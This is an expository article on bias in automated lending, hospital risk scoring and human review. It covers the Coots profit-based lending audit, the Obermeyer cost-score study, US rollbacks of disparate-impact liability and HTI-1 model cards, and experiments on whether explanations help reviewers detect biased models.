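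The letter need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The stated reason can still help an applicant find and correct an error, such as a wrong address history. And if a bank refuses a woman a loan, citing her income, and then lends to a man who earns the same, she has some initial evidence for a discrimination case.

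But applicants cannot learn of a gap between groups from even an accurate letter. Suppose a lender refuses 200 of 1,000 white applicants and 400 of 1,000 Black applicants, in each case mainly because of a short credit history. All 600 get a letter that correctly gives this reason. The approval rates are 80% and 60%, an impact ratio of 0.75, but no applicant can work that out. Even someone who collected all 600 letters could not, because the letters don't record race and the 1,400 approved applicants never received one. The letters also wouldn't help anyone judge whether another model could predict repayment as well with fewer refusals of Black applicants.

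### What Europeans can ask for

European law requires more detail. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Under EU data protection law, people subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The court held that this means an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to the person's data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that a company might comply by telling the person how far different data would have changed the result. If the company claims that an explanation would expose trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

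The applicant in the table might therefore learn that they would have passed with 25 more points for length of credit history, which is more useful than being told only "length of credit history". The right covers decisions well beyond lending, and it does not depend on the EU AI Act's separate right to an explanation.

It is still a right to information about one person. A woman might ask whether the result would have been different if she were a man. If the model never receives an applicant's sex, the company can truthfully answer no. But the model could still be systematically wrong about women, because the same credit record might predict repayment differently for women and men.

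### The Apple Card complaints

In November 2019 the software entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained on Twitter that his limit on Apple's new credit card was far higher than his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak reported a similar difference. By Hansson's account, customer service staff could not explain the decision and blamed the algorithm. Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card, denied considering sex when deciding credit limits.

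The duty to give reasons was little help, because many of the complaints were about low credit limits. Under Regulation B, a lender that offers less credit than the applicant asked for generally does not have to give reasons if the applicant accepts the offer. Explaining each spouse's limit could at most have accounted for the difference within one couple. It would not have shown whether women in general were getting lower limits than comparable men.

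The New York State Department of Financial Services could demand the bank's records. It analysed applications from New Yorkers since the card's launch and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination against women. Women and men with similar credit characteristics had generally received similar results. The bank could also identify the factors, such as debts, income and missed payments, behind the individual decisions that people had complained about. Spouses who share their money often have different credit records, for instance because one is only an additional user on the other's card. The department did, however, criticise the bank's customer service and lack of transparency.

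Better explanations would probably have spared the bank a scandal, but answering the accusation required data on many applicants. The department compared women and men with similar credit records. This is a good way to find out whether a lender treats similar applicants alike, but it assumes that the same record means the same risk for both sexes.

### An audit based on profit

*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined that assumption at a large, unnamed US online lending platform where software made all decisions on approval and price. The researchers, from Harvard and Stanford, obtained records of 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and every input to the platform's risk model. US law bars lenders from collecting the race or sex of applicants for such loans, so the platform estimated race from surnames and addresses,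 and sex from first names.

The audit looked for differences in price that differences in credit risk could not explain. Raw gaps in approvals or interest rates cannot identify these, since one group may be riskier on average. Auditors often try to account for this by comparing people with similar risk factors, but they may mistake a real difference in risk for discrimination if they leave out some of the lender's information. If they include all of it, they will find no effect of race in a model that never used race, even if the model badly misjudges one group.

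Default rates can also mislead. Suppose a lender predicts risk perfectly and approves everyone with less than a 10% chance of default. If most approved borrowers in one group have a 3% risk and most in another have a 7% risk, the groups will default at different rates even though the lender applied the same standard to both. Statisticians call this the problem of *inframarginality*, because the average borrower in a group may be far from the lender's cutoff.

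Coots and colleagues used a test that the economist Gary Becker proposed, which compares the lender's profit on each group. A lender that prices risk correctly charges riskier borrowers just enough more to cover their additional defaults, so it should earn about the same return on every group. Suppose it makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 at 20% interest and ten borrowers repay nothing. It gets back 90 × $1,200 = $108,000, a return of 8%. If it charges another group the same rate and 12 of 100 default, it gets back $105,600, a return of 5.6%. The lender has undercharged the second group for its risk, because it would have needed a rate of about 22.7% to earn 8%. Real borrowers repay monthly, so the researchers used the *internal rate of return*, the yearly rate at which the repayments are worth as much as the money lent.

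| Group | Average interest rate (APR) | Default rate | Lender's yearly return |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 19.4% | 10.7% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Hispanic | 20.3% | 12.4% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Asian | 19.1% | 10.6% | 8.3–8.8% |
| Black | 20.2% | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| Women | 19.6% | 10.5% | 9.1% |
| Men | 19.7% | 11.8% | 8.3% |

Black borrowers paid interest rates 0.8 percentage points higher than white borrowers, but the difference was too small to cover their higher default rate. Women paid almost the same rates as men, although they defaulted less. An auditor who looked only at interest rates would have worried about Black borrowers and seen no problem for women, whereas the returns on the loans suggest the opposite.

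### Why a blind model misjudged women and Black borrowers

The platform's risk score was the obvious possible cause, but the platform withheld it. The researchers therefore trained their own model on the same inputs, without race or sex. This model was well calibrated for white, Asian and Hispanic borrowers and for men. It clearly underestimated how often Black borrowers would default and slightly overestimated how often women would.

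A reconstructed score may differ from the original, so Coots and colleagues also looked at the interest rates the platform had charged. Rates should rise with the platform's estimate of risk, so borrowers charged the same rate should default about equally often. But at any given rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. This is good evidence that the original score had the same faults as the reconstruction. A regulator could run this check without seeing the model.

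Even a carefully built model can go wrong in this way. Two people with identical files may differ in something the files leave out, such as whether they have relatives who can lend them money in a bad month. If that factor is more common in one group, a model that is not given group membership will average over the difference and be wrong about both groups. The cause here is unknown, and the researchers suggest family support only as one possibility.

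With race and sex added, the model's predictions matched actual default rates in every group. Its AUC, the measure of overall accuracy, rose only from 0.665 to 0.667, well within the margin of error. A lender that checked only overall accuracy would have had no reason to suspect that the original model's predictions were off for some groups.

Under the corrected model, the approval rate would have fallen by about 3 percentage points for Black applicants and risen by 1.5 points for women. Interest rates would have risen by an average of 0.8 points for Black borrowers and 0.3 for men, and stayed about the same for women. US law forbids lenders to use the corrected model because it treats people differently by race and sex. Coots and colleagues argue that price differences unrelated to risk, like those they found, could also be unlawful under the disparate-impact doctrine. A lender might therefore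 be liable for these differences but forbidden to use the most direct way of removing them. It could look for extra inputs that capture what the file leaves out, but nobody knows what they are or whether lenders could collect them.

The correction also conflicts with the usual aim of fair-lending work. Upstart's monitor wanted a model that approved more Black applicants, whereas equalizing returns here would mean approving fewer and charging them more. Both approaches use group data, but they start from different ideas of what lenders owe people, and more data will not reconcile them. The finding about women creates less of a conflict, because correcting it would mostly help the group that paid too much for its risk.

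### How far to trust the profit test

Equal returns are a sign of fair pricing only if the lender wants the same return from everyone. This platform aimed for higher returns on riskier loans, as a cautious lender would. Black and male borrowers were among the groups with the highest losses and the highest target returns, so fair pricing should have produced slightly higher returns on their loans. Their returns were lower, which the platform's caution about risk makes harder to explain.

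Another possible explanation is that men and Black borrowers were pickier about offers. The loans they accepted would then be better deals even if the platform made equally fair offers to everyone. The researchers tested this on 125,345 applications from 2021 to 2023 by predicting the return on each approved loan if every applicant had taken the first offer. The gaps kept the same pattern. This test is weaker than the others because the predictions were based on people who had accepted loans, and only about 15% of approved applicants did. Acceptance rates give the explanation mixed support at best. Men accepted offers slightly less often than women, as it would suggest, but Black applicants accepted more often than white applicants.

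The timing of the loans is a stronger reason for doubt. A three-year loan from 2019 was still running when the pandemic arrived, which no model built in 2019 could have accounted for. If the disruption hurt Black borrowers' finances more than the platform could have foreseen, part of their lower return was bad luck. But Coots and colleagues cite other studies which found that consumer credit scores underestimate risk for Black borrowers and, among subprime borrowers, overestimate it for women. The pandemic alone is therefore unlikely to explain the same pattern here.

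Another major limitation of the test is that it can miss bias in approvals. If a lender turned away Black applicants at random and priced its remaining loans fairly, its returns would be equal across groups and the test would show no bias. The audit is therefore evidence only about the platform's prices. Estimating race from names and addresses also adds error, which probably makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

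An adverse action notice would not have revealed any of this. The women in the 2019 data got their loans, so the platform had no refusal to explain. If they had asked for reasons anyway, the platform could have listed the real inputs to their scores, which did not include sex.

### Washington gives up the test of results

While researchers were refining ways to test lenders' results, the federal government was abandoning disparate-impact liability, the doctrine that gives those tests much of their legal force. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". That November the CFPB proposed removing the doctrine from Regulation B. It received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed to the change, according to the final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation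 B)* (2026). The CFPB adopted the proposal unchanged in April 2026.

Regulation B had recognised disparate impact, under the name "effects test", since 1977. The new version, which was due to take effect on 21 July 2026, states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for it. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* (2026) explains that, under the new version, a neutral-looking factor breaks the rule only if a lender designed or applied it as a proxy, intending to favour or disfavour a group. The paper is from the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group that opposes the change.

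The government argues mainly from the wording of the Act, which forbids lenders to discriminate "on the basis of" race, sex and so on. Laws that the Supreme Court has read as covering disparate impact usually mention effects. The Fair Housing Act, for example, forbids people to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. The CFPB finds no such language in the credit law, and says earlier regulators relied entirely on committee reports from the 1970s. It also worries that lenders who fear liability for unequal results will consider race to avoid them, or hold back from useful innovations. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) defends the rule as a disciplined return to the text of the law.

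Critics reply that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in *Griggs v. Duke Power*, the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact, and that Congress had *Griggs* in mind when it wrote the credit law. A Senate report on the 1976 amendments cites the case and says courts may look at the effects of a lender's practices. Critics can also point out that the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act's section on home loans covers disparate impact, though that section has no language about effects either. The CFPB answers that the court barely explained this part of its ruling, and that the precedent it cited involved a law with explicit language about effects close by. The Supreme Court has never decided the question for the credit law, and commenters on both sides could name only one federal appeals court that had decided it directly, in favour of disparate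 impact.

The critics' best policy argument is that intent is very hard to prove, particularly when a model trained on past loans makes the decisions and nobody chose the pattern that hurts a group. The National Association of Consumer Advocates' *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025) adds that the CFPB could not give a concrete example of the harms it wanted to prevent.

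The technical evidence partly supports the government's worry about race-conscious lending. The most direct correction in the Coots audit puts race and sex into the model. But one search in the FinRegLab experiment narrowed the approval gap using models built without race data, so lenders can sometimes reduce unequal results without considering anyone's race in a credit decision.

The National Fair Housing Alliance challenged the rule in court in Washington, arguing among other things that the CFPB had done an inadequate cost-benefit analysis and failed to answer substantial comments. The Alliance's lawyers include Relman Colfax, the firm that monitored Upstart. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community development groups filed a second suit in federal district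 court in Boston on 29 October 2026.

The Federal Trade Commission, which polices many nonbank lenders, has also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims, according to *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (Berry, 2026). In January 2026, the housing department proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation.

### What lenders still have to do

Mortgage borrowers can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling stands whatever the housing department does with its regulation. Borrowers with credit cards, car loans and personal loans have a harder time. They can ask a judge to reject the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, since courts no longer have to defer to agencies on what a law means, or they can sue under state law. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New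 York among the states with strong statutes. California's legislature has passed a bill to increase fair-lending enforcement, according to Place (2026), in *As feds retreat, California boosts fair-lending enforcement*.

The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids. For the reasons above, not every fairer model involves such choices, but the Coots audit shows that the conflict with federal law can be real.

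Large lenders may change less than either side expects. Several industry commenters told the CFPB that housing and state law would still require them to examine the effects of their policies, and asked for confirmation that they could keep estimating applicants' race to do so. An online lender that makes only personal loans, in states without such laws, has much less reason to examine those effects. If it found that women were paying more than their risk justified, federal regulators would no longer treat the gap as a violation in itself, but adding sex to the model to correct it would still be illegal.

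Lenders must still tell refused applicants why they were refused, for example because of "length of credit history", since NCLC lists adverse action notices among the parts of Regulation B that the April rule left unchanged. The notices may matter more than before in cases of deliberate discrimination, because a lender whose stated reasons don't match its treatment of other applicants will look as if it has something to hide. But the applicant has to find those other applicants, and a separate rule of 1 May 2026 makes that harder for small businesses. Under that rule, described in CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, small-business lenders no longer have to report their prices or their reasons for denying credit to the government. A woman refused a business loan will still get a notice about her own application, but the federal data will not show whether lenders gave other women the same reason more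 often than men.

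## A hospital risk score that predicted cost instead of illness

The online lender in the Coots audit was right to predict default, but its predictions were wrong for women and Black borrowers. A commercial risk score that US health systems used in the 2010s predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but spending was the wrong target because the hospitals wanted to know who was sick.

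In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues uncovered the problem using records from one large academic hospital. The records cover 2013 to 2015, so the findings describe an old version of the product. Researchers still use the case as the standard example of bias caused by the choice of what to predict.

### How the score worked

Health systems used the score to fill places in high-risk care management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Each year the software scored patients using data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. At the hospital in the study, patients in the top 3% automatically qualified for consideration. For anyone else in the top 45%, the patient's own doctor decided whether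 the programme would help. By industry estimates, tools of this type scored about 200 million Americans a year.

The score predicted the patient's total medical costs in the coming year. This seemed reasonable because sick people cost more and the programmes were partly meant to save money. Insurers also record costs carefully, whereas no single number measures illness.

The health system spent an average of $1,801 a year less on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but poorer patients may still lack transport, childcare or time off work. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to distrust of the health system and to doctors' treatment of Black patients. In one trial they cite, Black patients took up more preventive care when randomly assigned to a Black doctor.

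Suppose a typical white patient costs $2,500 a year per chronic condition and a typical Black patient $2,000. If a programme takes everyone whose predicted cost is at least $10,000, a white patient gets in with four conditions and a Black patient needs five. The model predicts both patients' costs correctly, and it can do so without data on race, because people who get less care have fewer visits and smaller bills in their claims.

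### The gap at equal scores

The researchers compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as white. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Test results also showed that, at a given score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. The test results strengthen the finding because a count of diagnoses can miss illness in people who seldom see a doctor.

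The same score looked fair when measured against cost. Among patients in the top 5%, costs the following year averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. The score was close to calibrated for cost but not for illness, which shows that calibration for one outcome does not guarantee calibration for another.

Comparing selection rates would have hidden the under-selection of Black patients and suggested a bias against white patients instead. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 17.7% of those above the automatic cut-off, so roughly 4.5% of Black patients and 2.8% of white patients were above it in a given year. An auditor applying the four-fifths rule would have concluded that the score disadvantaged white patients. But Black patients were so much sicker on average that even a selection rate 1.6 times as high as white patients' was too low.

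To estimate how much too low the Black share was, the researchers simulated a correction. They replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until Black and white patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The Black share of the selected group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A hospital could not expect a better model to produce the same increase, because the simulation used patients' actual conditions, which are not available when a model makes its predictions.

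### Changing the target

For a more realistic estimate, the researchers trained three new models on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the rest. All three left out race and differed only in what they predicted. "Avoidable" costs are those from emergency visits and hospital stays. The middle columns give the share of each outcome that the top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Target | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Active chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
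|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting chronic conditions instead of total costs nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. The new model was better at finding sick patients, though worse at finding those with high costs.

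The avoidable-cost model provides the strongest argument against the original target. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management works mainly by preventing the crises that send people to hospital, but it increases spending on primary care and help at home and does not lower spending overall. Even a hospital concerned only with money therefore had reason to predict avoidable costs, which would have raised the Black share from 14.1% to 21.0%.

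The automated searches that worked for lenders would not have fixed this score, because they do not test whether the target is the right one. The score already selected Black patients at a higher rate, so software set to equalise selection rates would have selected fewer of them.

The researchers contacted the vendor, which they do not name, only after finishing their analysis. The vendor repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients nationwide and confirmed the bias. Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the vendor then tested a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758. When the paper came out, they were still working towards a version the vendor could release.

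### What the three tools would have shown

Feature attribution, which divides a score among a model's inputs, would probably have reassured a doctor. For a high-scoring patient, it might have listed diabetes, a recent hospital stay, several prescriptions and last year's bills, all believable signs of illness. For a sick patient who scored too low, it would have listed mostly things that had not happened, such as specialist visits and operations, and their absence would have made the patient look healthy.

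Explanations can still provide a clue. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application*, published in 2022, describes a stroke model whose significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. These have little to do with strokes, but they are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care. A reviewer who noticed them might wonder whether the model was measuring illness or access to doctors. The problem was harder to notice in the cost score, because its inputs were related to illness.

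The score could have passed a robustness test. Testers would normally have checked whether it still predicted cost in other hospitals and years, and a score can pass that check while missing the same kinds of sick patients everywhere. The vendor's own replication suggests that the bias was quite stable, since it appeared in a national dataset about 75 times the size of the original sample.

The score's target was public. In 2016 the Society of Actuaries compared ten of the most widely used scores, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost. Health researchers had known for at least two decades that Black patients received less care than white patients with the same needs. Anyone who connected these facts could have suspected the problem, but disclosure helped only readers who asked whether cost was a fair substitute for need. The 2022 checklist now tells hospitals to ask this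 question. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, similarly urge developers to state their assumptions about things they cannot observe, such as how access to care affects spending.

The researchers found the bias because they had each patient's score, race and health in one dataset. With only scores and race, the programme would have seemed to favour Black patients. With costs added, the score would have looked accurate for everyone. Without race, the researchers could have seen that some patients were sicker than their scores implied, but not which group those patients belonged to. They also knew the model's inputs and target, so they could explain the gap once they had measured it.

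Doctors saw much of the same information one patient at a time, but they corrected little of the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have made that share 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing those with the worst predicted health at each score would have made it 26.9%. Administrative rules also affected who could enrol, so doctors were not wholly responsible for the result.

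### A federal label for predictive software

US regulators later required vendors to disclose more about tools like this one. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic health record software. Certification is voluntary for vendors, but hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programmes. Healthcare Business Today's *Navigating The HTI-1 Final Rule* puts the certification programme's reach at more than 96% of hospitals.

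The HTI-1 rule gave vendors of certified software until the end of 2024 to start providing 31 "source attributes" for each predictive tool they supplied, such as a sepsis alert. People in the industry call this set of attributes a model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), an essay critical of the rule's later repeal, lists the main contents: who built and paid for the tool, its intended use, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the vendor will maintain it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that vendors had to disclose any use of demographic data and social determinants of health, and to write everything in plain language. These disclosures were meant to help users judge whether a tool was fair, appropriate, valid, effective and safe. Vendors also had to manage their tools' risks.

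A model card for the cost score would have given a careful reader a chance to notice the central problem, a mismatch between the model's output, predicted medical cost, and its intended use, choosing patients for extra care. But the vendor could also have truthfully reported that the model did not use race and that it predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients, and a hurried reader would have found both statements reassuring.

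Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that the rule covered only predictive tools that came as part of certified software. A hospital that bought a risk score separately and ran it outside that software had no right to a card under the rule.

### The decision to remove it

ONC has now repealed the requirement. Its proposal, open for comment until 27 February 2026, would have removed 34 of the certification programme's 60 criteria. ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in October. It removes only 14 criteria and revises seven, according to Vaidya's *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (2026). But it still ends both the model card requirement and the risk-management duty from 28 December 2026.

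ONC argues mainly that clinicians rarely opened the cards while caring for patients. It also argues that compliance costs discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* notes that the agency's proposal had already cited a lack of demonstrated clinical benefit. The health department expects savings of $1.55 billion, according to Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026), but that estimate covers the whole rule, so it is little help in judging what the cards cost.

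Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments on the cards opposed removing them. The California Attorney General's Office (2026) compared the cards to nutrition labels. Some commenters argued that bedside clinicians were never the main audience. A hospital's purchasing and safety committees can read a card before the hospital adopts a tool, then use it to check whether the tool performs as the vendor promised. Many predictive tools in health records fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices, which weakens ONC's argument that other regulators already oversee these tools.

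The commenters are right that counting how often clinicians open a card is a poor test of its value, since a committee might read it once and reject the tool for every patient in the hospital. But supporters of the cards can point to little public evidence of what vendors wrote on them, or of any hospital that rejected or corrected a biased tool after reading one. The requirement will have lasted less than two years. ONC could have learned more from checking a sample of cards and asking hospital committees how they used them than from counting clicks.

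Official checks on results can uncover problems that a label would not. Nonalgorithmic contrasts the repeal with a Medicare pilot in six states, in which vendors use AI to help decide whether to approve treatments in advance. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained government records on the pilot through a lawsuit. They show that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and that the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests. A vendor's description of its training data would not have revealed this difference. The figures are not broken down by race, so they do not reveal racial bias either.

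Hospitals can still ask for the 31 attributes in their contracts, as Nonalgorithmic recommends, although a small hospital may have trouble getting a large vendor to agree. They can also repeat the test that exposed the bias in the cost score. The original researchers ran it without the vendor's help, and a hospital generally already has the patient scores, recorded race and laboratory results it needs. The check may not need many patients. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, a 2025 study, tested a method called AEquity on the same problem and identified the least biased target from 1,024 records, split evenly by race. The researchers gave the method total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions to choose from, so a hospital using it would have to come up with alternatives to cost itself.

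## Do explanations help human reviewers catch a biased system?

The hospital's doctors could decide which high-scoring patients to enrol, yet they corrected little of the risk score's bias. Many companies rely on the same safeguard, a person who sees the system's output and can overrule it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 figure from the careers company Resume Builder that only 21% of companies rejected job applicants without human review. Advocates of explainability hope that reviewers will spot more bad recommendations if each one comes with an explanation.

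Researchers have tested whether explanations help by measuring whether people feel that a system is fair, whether they can tell that it is biased, and whether their final decisions become fairer. These don't always go together. A loan officer might notice that a model marks women down and follow it anyway, or might distrust the model without knowing which of its refusals to reverse.

### How fair a model seems

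In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) studied people's opinions of a model that predicted whether criminal defendants in Florida would reoffend. They recruited 160 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and showed each worker six defendants. The model used race, age, type of charge and criminal record. Some participants saw a version that was trained on the raw data and treated being Black as a sign of higher risk. Others saw a version that was trained on adjusted data and gave race very little weight.

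Each participant saw one of four styles of explanation. One showed the weight of every input as a row of plus or minus signs. Another gave the share of past defendants in each category, such as each age group, who had the predicted outcome. A third, the "what if" style, listed the changes to a defendant's details that would have reversed the prediction. The last reported what had happened to past defendants with the same details.

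Participants rated the raw-data model as less fair than the adjusted one. They also gave lower ratings when changing a defendant's race would have reversed the prediction. These cases were clearest in the "what if" style, where participants read that a white defendant would have received a different prediction. But this lowered ratings only among participants who already thought using race was unfair. About a third thought using race was fair or had no strong view, and they rated the raw-data model no less fair than the adjusted one. The researchers found this pattern only after adding participants' attitudes to their analysis, and each combination of model and style had about 20 participants, so it needs confirmation.

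A reviewer at work would also see far fewer of these revealing cases than the two in every six that Dodge and colleagues deliberately included. Race changed the raw-data model's prediction for only 23 of about 1,000 test defendants, all of them close calls. Race counted against Black defendants in the other cases too, but a "what if" explanation would not have shown it.

Their participants only rated fairness and could not overrule the model. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) also measured perceptions, in a loan scenario with 267 people. Explanations and the chance to contest a decision each made the process seem fairer in some respect, but there was no evidence that human oversight did. A lender could therefore make its process seem fairer by adding explanations while still refusing the same people.

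### When the bias works through a proxy

Loan officers are more likely to see a proxy for race or sex than race or sex itself, which lending law generally keeps out of models. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues compared the two cases in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023). They used real loans from Prosper, a US lending website, and assigned the borrowers invented genders so that men repaid on time more often. One type of model received each borrower's gender, while the other received the borrower's university instead and learned to rate applicants from women's colleges lower.

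The 350 participants each judged 20 applicants while seeing the model's prediction for each one. Some also saw a bar chart showing how much each input had moved the prediction towards on-time or late repayment. In each set of ten applicants, the model predicted that three of the five men but only two of the five women would repay on time. The researchers treated these predictions as approvals, which gives an impact ratio of 0.67.

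The researchers didn't mention fairness until participants had finished the first ten applicants. Then they told everyone that the model had failed the four-fifths rule. They also told some of the participants who saw universities which ones were associated with women, and gave the rest only a general warning about proxies. In the table, "full disclosure" means the four-fifths result plus the list of universities.

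| What the researchers added | Participants' rating of the model's fairness (1 to 5) | Impact ratio of participants' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations, gender shown | 0.89 lower | 0.13 lower |
| Explanations, university shown | no clear change | 0.10 lower |
| Full disclosure, for people without explanations | 0.42 lower | no clear change |
| Full disclosure, for people with explanations | 0.66 lower | 0.16 higher |
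| Explanations and full disclosure, compared with neither | 0.46 lower | no clear change |

When the chart included gender, participants were much better at recognising the bias, but their decisions were less fair. They approved women 13 percentage points less often than participants without a chart did, while approvals of men barely changed. When the chart included university, participants were no better at recognising the bias and approved women 7 points less often. In every condition, their decisions were still more equal than the model's.

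Full disclosure raised approvals of women by 10 points among people who had the charts, though this mostly undid the harm the charts had caused. People with both charts and disclosure recognised the bias more often than people with neither, but their decisions were not measurably fairer.

The cause of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. Everyone received some disclosure before the second ten applicants, so practice could explain part of it. The disclosure also told decision makers to follow the four-fifths rule, and some participants may simply have obeyed. That would still be useful to an employer, but the improvement would come more from a clear rule than from a better understanding of the model.

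A company can disclose a bias and its proxy only after finding them, which requires data on results by group. By then, it could often fix the model instead. Goyal and colleagues accept this but point out that some companies cannot change the models they use, for instance because they rent access from a supplier. Disclosure makes most sense for those companies.

### Why innocent-looking reasons reassure

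The participants' written comments suggest how the charts misled them. Without a chart, people judged universities by their own impressions, and one dismissed a mixed college as not particularly prestigious although the model counted it in the applicant's favour. With a chart, they tended to rate universities as the model did, and one wrote that an applicant from a women's college "didn't go to a good college".

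This participant had apparently taken a negative bar as information about the college, when it showed only what the model had learned from biased records. Reviewers who see only a prediction of late payment have to think of a reason themselves, whereas a chart gives them one, and "university" sounds like a sensible thing for a lender to consider. Some people deferred to the model even after learning it was biased. One wrote that if the AI was discriminating, "it probably has a good reason to".

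Explanations may also continue to make people's decisions less fair after they lose access to the AI. Wang, Liang and Yin found this in a 2023 experiment on bidding for rental housing, according to Goyal and colleagues.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, isolated the effect of explanations by keeping the AI's recommendations the same. They asked 600 people to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher, with a bonus for accuracy. The AI recommended an answer for each biography, getting eight right and six wrong. Its mistakes all followed a gender stereotype, with three female professors labeled "teachers" and three male teachers labeled "professors".

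A third of the participants saw no explanation. Another third saw highlights on words related to the job, such as "faculty" or "kindergarten". The rest saw highlights on words associated with gender, such as "husband" or "she". The researchers had trained two models on different vocabularies and chosen biographies on which the models agreed, so both sets of highlights were genuine.

Neither kind of highlighting made participants more accurate. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, a summary from the business school of one of the researchers, reports that participants who saw gendered words considered the AI less fair and overruled it 4.5 percentage points more often than those who saw job-related words. But they were no better at identifying wrong recommendations. Participants who saw job-related words made more decisions that fitted the stereotype, such as calling men professors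 when they were teachers, and the gap in error rates between women and men widened.

With gendered words, the gap narrowed even though accuracy stayed the same. The study's biographies show how this can happen. The AI mislabelled three of the four women professors and none of the three men professors. It also mislabelled three of the four men teachers and none of the three women teachers. Both gaps were 75 percentage points. If a suspicious reviewer changes two women from "teacher" to "professor" and only one of them is a professor, that corrects one mistake and adds another, so eight of the 14 labels are still right. But the error rate falls to 50% for women professors and rises to 33% for women teachers, which reduces the two gaps to 50 and 42 points.

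These decisions are fairer by the usual measures, which is a gain if the aim is to share mistakes more evenly. But the improvement came from a general suspicion of the AI, which can do harm elsewhere. In the Coots lending audit, a reviewer who distrusted any model that included sex among its inputs would have rejected the model that was more accurate about women.

### Reviewers' own biases

Reviewers who can overrule a system can also apply their own prejudices. A third of Dodge's participants saw no clear problem with using race, so an explanation showing that a system uses it would not trouble them. A recruiter who thinks little of women's colleges may even take a biased model as confirmation of that view.

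Software is sometimes less biased than the people who review its decisions. *Computer says 'no' (2023)*, a study of bias in ChatGPT, describes a field study by Pisanelli in which automated CV screening reduced the gender gap in interview invitations by almost two-thirds compared with manual screening by recruiters. If those recruiters had reviewed the software's choices and overruled the ones they disliked, they might have restored part of the gap. An employer therefore can't tell whether its reviewers' corrections are an improvement unless it knows how they decide without the system.

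### Following a biased recommendation

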